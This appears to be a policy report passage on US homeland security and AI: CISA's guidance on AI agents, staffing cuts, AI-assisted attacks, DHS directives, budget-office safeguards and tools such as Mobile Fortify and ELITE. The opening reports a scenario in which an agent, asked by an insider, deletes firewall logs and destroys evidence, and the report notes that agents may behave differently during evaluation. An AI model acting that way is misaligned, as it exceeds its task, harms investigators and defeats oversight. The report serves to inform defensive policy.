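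One of its scenarios shows why. A company lets an agent write to any file on its devices so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which destroys evidence that investigators might need. The remedy is *least privilege*, the old rule that each person or program should have only the access its job requires. An agent that couldn't delete logs wouldn't destroy this evidence, however someone phrased the request. Ordinary security can thus limit the harm from prompt injection even though it can't reliably prevent the injection.

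Testing is harder to fit into CISA's scheme. Testers normally assume that a program will work in use as it did in the test, but the agencies warned that agents based on language models may behave differently during an evaluation. The advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks also came late, because the agencies acknowledged in the same document that agents already supported "mission-critical capabilities" in infrastructure and defence.

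### What help can CISA still give?

Testing a company's network or helping it during an attack takes many more people than publishing advice. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 CISA employees had been fired or had quit under Trump by August 2026. Industry leaders and local officials told one senator that they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support".

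The administration has conflicting plans for CISA. Its budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would cut nearly 900 more posts and over $700 million, yet acting director Nick Andersen is recruiting. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late November, about 400 candidates were going through hiring or clearance and he planned at least 600 more hires. If all of them joined, CISA would gain roughly as many people as it lost, but it would not recover the experience of those who left.

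CISA has had no confirmed director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026, the Trump administration removed Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting director who had uploaded files to ChatGPT. The nominee for director, Palantir security executive Mike LoSapio, faces opposition from senators of both parties.

On 26 October CISA published a ten-page strategy, "CISA 2030". It largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles, according to Starks (2026) in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*. CISA intends to lead national analysis and coordination to secure new technologies, including "superintelligence", according to Pogorelec (2026) in *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical*. That term probably just means AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". CISA is to begin reviewing its services within 60 days and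 make changes over the following 180, so companies may not know until mid-2027 what help they can expect.

CISA's staffing matters more because of how it divides AI work with NIST, the federal standards agency. Spring and Bawa described the arrangement in late 2024. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, led government testing of advanced models before release, and CISA contributed cybersecurity expertise. NIST also led on standards, while CISA helped make them practical. CISA's own job was to test systems already in use, for example by trying to break into them. It had begun to receive requests to test language models this way and expected more. This work is labour-intensive, and demand could grow further. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a proposal in August to make CISA the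 lead agency for a new critical infrastructure sector for AI.

Meanwhile, the White House has given part of CISA's usual role to a new task force. On 4 October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and in November he also became acting national cyber director.

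CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency may be helping out of public view, but operators need to know whom to call when they are attacked.

At a meeting on 12 November, the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA's 2025 playbook was supposed to ease this problem. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also assigned DHS an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which companies could warn each other of threats. It is unclear whether that centre is operating,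 and neither Starks's account of the October strategy nor Sabin's November survey of federal cyber defence mentions it. DHS had also abolished the council where agencies and infrastructure companies used to plan together.

### Is basic security enough against AI-assisted attacks?

In August 2026 federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to infrastructure from attackers using AI-generated scripts. On 24 November Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

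The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published its own assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), that month. It describes a February case that fits the British finding. An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices. They had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication, the second check (such as a code sent to a phone) that makes a stolen password much less useful. Basic precautions would probably have stopped the attack.

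In a more worrying case from June, an attacker built a laboratory to develop malware that security products would miss. AI agents gathered techniques from security research, tried malicious code against different products and reported the results. Strong passwords may keep such an attacker out, but they don't help a company notice one who gets in another way. If attackers use AI to exploit a new flaw within hours, a utility that sensibly installs updates every month can still be too late. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Sabin that even the largest technology companies were struggling to keep up.

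GAO offered policymakers 16 options without choosing among them. One is to improve the use of basic security practices. Others go further, such as requiring a person to authorise consequential actions by AI security tools and keeping a predictable fallback for when those tools fail. GAO also found no widely accepted way to measure how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so it is hard to predict how long the British finding will hold.

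For now, that finding is the best evidence that the basic advice works, because it rests on real attacks. But it shows what good practice would prevent if followed, and the February attacker succeeded because the devices' owners hadn't followed it. Multi-factor authentication was standard advice long before 2026, and another document recommending it would probably change little. A small water utility is more likely to benefit from someone who scans its network, finds the exposed device and helps to fix it. CISA offers scans and technical help, but it has far fewer people to provide them than in January 2025.

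## What limits the department's own use of AI, and do the limits work?

The department's own directives limit how it uses AI, as do the safeguards that the White House Office of Management and Budget sets for federal agencies. The safeguards have forced some useful checks, including a test for bias that ICE had neglected. But DHS decides which of its tools need the safeguards, and ICE agents used a face recognition app on the street for months before the agency assessed the app's risks.

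### The department's own directives

DHS told its agencies in its general AI policy of September 2023 not to build systems that make or support decisions through "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, gender, nationality and similar traits. Directive 026-11, issued the same month, set more specific rules for face recognition. DHS promised to test every use of the technology for unintended bias and to retest periodically. U.S. citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. Officers could not take enforcement action based solely on a match, and the privacy, civil rights and technology offices would review each new use. The law firm Perkins Coie also lists a ban on using face recognition for "indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring".

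DHS removed this directive from its website shortly after 14 February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. That alone does not revoke it, but WIRED later reported that DHS had also removed its department-wide limits on face recognition, so the directive probably no longer binds anyone.

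Some of its protections survive in Directive 139-08, which DHS issued on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It covers all AI and replaced the general policy of 2023. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists what DHS staff may not do:

- rely on AI output as the sole basis for an enforcement action or for denying government benefits
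- use AI to make or support decisions based on unlawful or improper consideration of traits such as race or religion, or of predictions about someone's future behaviour
- profile, target or discriminate against people on the same grounds
- carry out "unlawful or improper" large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals
- share data or AI output with outsiders who will use it in ways that break the law or government policy

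The list ends with a general ban on any use that violates law or policy. Several of these prohibitions depend on the word "improper", which gives the officials who apply them a lot of discretion. In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud before it happens. These services sound like what DHS prohibited, but an ICE spokesperson said only that the agency would assess whether any AI in the contract is consistent with the directive.

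DHS revised the directive the same month. It kept the ban on improper mass monitoring almost unchanged, removed language about equity and underserved communities, and told its agencies to share their AI code and models with each other. The most important addition lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can issue waivers with no time limit, without independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, and without telling Congress or the public.

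A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought a capable official could justify almost anything under that condition. The officer still can't authorise an arrest that the law forbids. But the condition preserves only the protections that other rules already require, so the officer can waive any that DHS added on its own. Under the procedure Bowman describes, outsiders might never find out about such a waiver.

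### The budget office's safeguards

The budget office's rules are harder for DHS to change. Biden's budget director, Young (2024), signed *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10. It required agencies to identify any AI that affected people's rights or safety and to follow minimum practices when using it. Agencies had until December 2024 to comply, stop using the tool or get an extension.

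Trump's budget office replaced it with memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 but kept most of the structure. According to ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, the new memo replaced the earlier risk classification with a single category, "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The agency must test such a tool before using it, assess its likely impact, watch for harm and train the staff who use it. The agency must also provide a fail-safe, a way for people to appeal and a channel for feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the tool.

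There are two main exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration. A Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement, but *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* explains that the agency must publish the waiver and report it to the budget office. This procedure is much better than the one in the department's revised directive.

The best evidence that the safeguards can work comes from ICE's "Hurricane Score". From February 2019, ICE used this model to rate from one to five how likely a person released from detention under monitoring was to abscond. Hysen (2024), in *AI at DHS*, wrote that a review under the 2024 memo had found too little testing for bias. His team and ICE then compared the scores with who had absconded and found that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. By then ICE had used the score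 for more than five years, and it retired the tool in 2026.

The current memo supports that kind of test less strongly. Agencies must still consider data on protected groups in their impact assessments, but EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the budget office dropped its explicit requirement to check whether a tool works worse for some groups.

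### How DHS can rule that a tool is not high-impact

The budget office presumed in both memos that AI in certain fields, including law enforcement and biometrics, needed the safeguards. An agency can overturn that presumption after examining how it uses the tool. At DHS in 2024, the official responsible for AI in each component made the first judgement with lawyers and technical experts. The department's technology, privacy and civil rights offices reviewed it, and Hysen, as Chief AI Officer, made the final decision.

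Sometimes the exemption is sensible. USCIS, the immigration benefits agency, has a tool that warns work permit applicants when their photograph is too poor to print. Applicants can ignore the warning, and the tool does not affect whether USCIS grants the permit. It falls into a presumed category only because it handles biometric images.

CBP's surveillance towers are a harder case. Their cameras and other sensors scan the border, and AI is used to identify whether an object is a person. Hysen exempted them because agents look at every alert before deciding what to do. He said he would have decided differently if the AI had predicted who was a smuggler, or if its alerts had sent out agents automatically. He still told CBP to apply the safeguards, because of the public interest in the towers.

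Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objected that the whole purpose of an alert is to start a chain of events that ends with agents detaining someone. It also noted that the test requires "*a* principal basis", so the AI's output need only be an important factor in the decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, added that agents can't watch the entire border, so the alerts determine where they go.

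The human check in this case is real, because an agent can easily see whether a picture shows a person or a cow. But the budget office's test is about why the agents acted, not how well people catch the AI's mistakes. If the agents drove to a particular spot because of an alert, the alert was surely a principal basis for going there.

### What the inventories count

These rulings appear in the AI use case inventory. DHS listed 67 uses in 2023 and 158 active ones in December 2024, but the two counts are not directly comparable. The 2023 list included ideas that DHS never carried out and tools that were not AI. For 2024, DHS merged similar entries and added sensitive uses that it had previously left out. It also published 54 pieces of information about each use, up from 17.

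In January 2026, DHS reported 205 active uses of AI. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) divides them into 51 that were high-impact, 46 that DHS presumed were high-impact but then ruled were not, and 108 others. Many of the 46 exemptions were at CBP and ICE. In December 2024, Hysen exempted 27 uses and kept 39 in the stricter categories, so exemptions have since grown somewhat faster than the uses that need safeguards.

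Some reports give a total of 238 instead. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) describes all 238 as deployed, but the extra 33 are probably inactive entries. A similar gap appeared a year earlier. The agency totals in DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) add up to 197, although only 158 uses were active, and one of the status labels on that list was "inactive". Some of the uses counted as active are tools that staff have not started using.

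Both totals exclude DHS's intelligence units, national security systems, most research, and ordinary commercial products that staff use for routine work.

### The update of July 2026

DHS posted a revised inventory in mid-July 2026, in a file dated 12 June. The revision filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact tools, more than three months after the budget office's deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had been happening with those tools between April and July.

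Other changes left less information in the inventory. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. The department did explain its downgrade of a visa database with face recognition, describing the database as an advanced search function. TSA's entry for an assistant that sorted customer queries disappeared without explanation.

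ICE had reported that its licence plate reader became operational in September 2025. It later changed the tool's status back to "pilot" and deleted the safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Limited pilots are exempt from the safeguard requirements, so the new label may have removed ICE's duty to finish that work. ICE gave no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether it scaled the tool back.

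The update also corrected some earlier entries. TSA reclassified a screening tool called "Answer Engine" as high-impact and described its safeguards, although it said an appeal process was not applicable. ICE disclosed that a high-impact translation service for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE and CBP agents use to identify people they stop. ICE has used it since May 2025. An agent photographs someone's face, and the app sends the picture to a CBP service that looks for a match. If it finds none, the agent can use the phone's camera to capture fingerprints and search the department's main biometric database.

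According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary of an internal privacy document, people cannot refuse the scan, agents may scan them regardless of citizenship, and DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing. ICE had used the app 100,000 times by February 2026, according to WIRED.

The opt-out in the 2023 face recognition directive never covered law enforcement, so it would not have helped anyone on the street. The directive's testing and review requirements were more relevant. WIRED reported that DHS approved the app after dismantling its centralised privacy reviews. Directive 139-08 still bans acting on AI output alone, but an agent can probably comply by citing one other reason for suspicion, however weak.

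DHS classifies Mobile Fortify as high-impact, so all the budget office's safeguards apply. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or its plan for monitoring harm. It had no adequate fail-safe and no way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April to comply, so this did not break the rules, but ICE was using the app at scale without protections that the budget office considered a minimum.

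By the June update, ICE was reporting that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it published no monitoring results or error rate. It also said it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which CBP operates. ICE may therefore know little about how often the app is wrong in the conditions its own agents face. Someone stopped on a pavement may be moving, in poor light and without papers, whereas a traveller at a border crossing stands still and usually carries a passport that an officer can compare with the match.

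The strongest objection to the app is that, as WIRED reported, it cannot reliably verify who someone is. Yet ICE told officers in a leaked email to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". A match is useful as a lead, but dangerous if an agent trusts it over what the person says or the documents they show. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using the app, arguing that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of colour.

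The problem may also spread beyond DHS. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had released a similar app to local police who help with immigration enforcement. After a scan, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who follows that instruction relies almost entirely on the AI.

### ELITE

Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting for Enforcement (ELITE) is a tool from the data company Palantir. It uses generative AI to extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. ICE officers then use the addresses to find people they want to deport. Palantir also has a $30 million contract, reported in April 2025, to build ICE a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS.

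DHS presumed that ELITE was high-impact, then ruled that it was not. It argued that the tool produces only addresses in a standard format, and that officers review and validate each lead before deciding what to do. ICE therefore doesn't have to meet the budget office's minimum requirements for high-impact AI when it uses ELITE.

The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), gives this argument some support because its rules apply to the functions of a system that rely on AI, not to the entire system. According to 404 Media, ELITE also shows officers a map of potential deportation targets in an area. If AI only reads the addresses and ordinary software draws the map, DHS can reasonably assess the address reading on its own.

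Even so, the exemption is hard to defend. Officers go to a house because they believe a particular person lives there, so the address is a main reason for going. If the AI misreads a number or picks out an old address, armed officers may arrive at a stranger's door. A person checking the result against the original warrant would catch the misread number but might not know the address was old.

Froude objects more broadly that people can't review an AI's output without being influenced by it, because the system has already filtered what they see. She is partly right, since an officer can check the addresses on a list but can't easily notice one that the AI missed. Taken to its limit, though, her argument would make almost every search tool high-impact, and the category would lose its purpose. A better test would be whether the officer has the time and information to find a mistake before acting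 on it.

DHS has also been inconsistent about which tools need safeguards. In 2024 Hysen ruled that the Hurricane Score needed them because it was one of many factors that informed officers' decisions. DHS now treats a supporting role as a reason to exempt ELITE and most of the other exempted tools. If ELITE were classed as high-impact, ICE could keep using it but would have to test how often the addresses are wrong, monitor the consequences and give people a way to complain.

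### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined the department's cybersecurity AI. The public inventory listed only two such tools, and DHS officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. DHS's process for reviewing inventory entries did not include checking whether they were AI.

The other tool detects personal information in cyber threat reports so that CISA doesn't share it unnecessarily. GAO then compared the tool with 11 practices from its own guide to accountable AI. DHS had fully implemented four and partly implemented five. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or assessed whether the data was reliable. DHS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, and GAO has closed them all as implemented. CISA now tracks the tool's false detections, for example, and each DHS agency has a manager responsible for the accuracy of its inventory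 entries.

This shows that outside auditors can get DHS to improve, although a tool that removes personal data is much less contentious than one that helps agents find people. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier review of 23 agencies, made three more recommendations to DHS, all still open in mid-2024. One was to include all required information in the inventory. GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained it.

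That finding covered whether DHS had filled in the form, not whether the tools work. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued in October that the public still can't judge the risks of particular systems. An answer such as "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" can complete a required field without showing how often Mobile Fortify misidentifies people.

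On 30 January 2025, the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, published a broader audit of how DHS governed AI. The auditors credited DHS with appointing a Chief AI Officer and issuing guidance, but found that it had no plan for carrying out its AI strategy. They also found 66 AI uses, including ICE's face recognition system, that DHS had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. According to Lawfare, records that advocacy groups obtained in a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23.

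Some of this was out of date by the time the audit appeared, because Hysen had announced in December 2024 that the inventory now included every use the budget office's memo covered. The findings about oversight were more serious. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the privacy office had no formal process for choosing which programmes to review or checking that the reviews were finished. The civil rights office had drafted but not completed a framework for assessing AI risks. The Inspector General blamed a shortage of resources in both offices.

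It is unclear how many of the audit's 20 recommendations DHS has carried out. One was to finish the civil rights framework and properly fund the office's oversight of AI. The administration has since moved to close that office.
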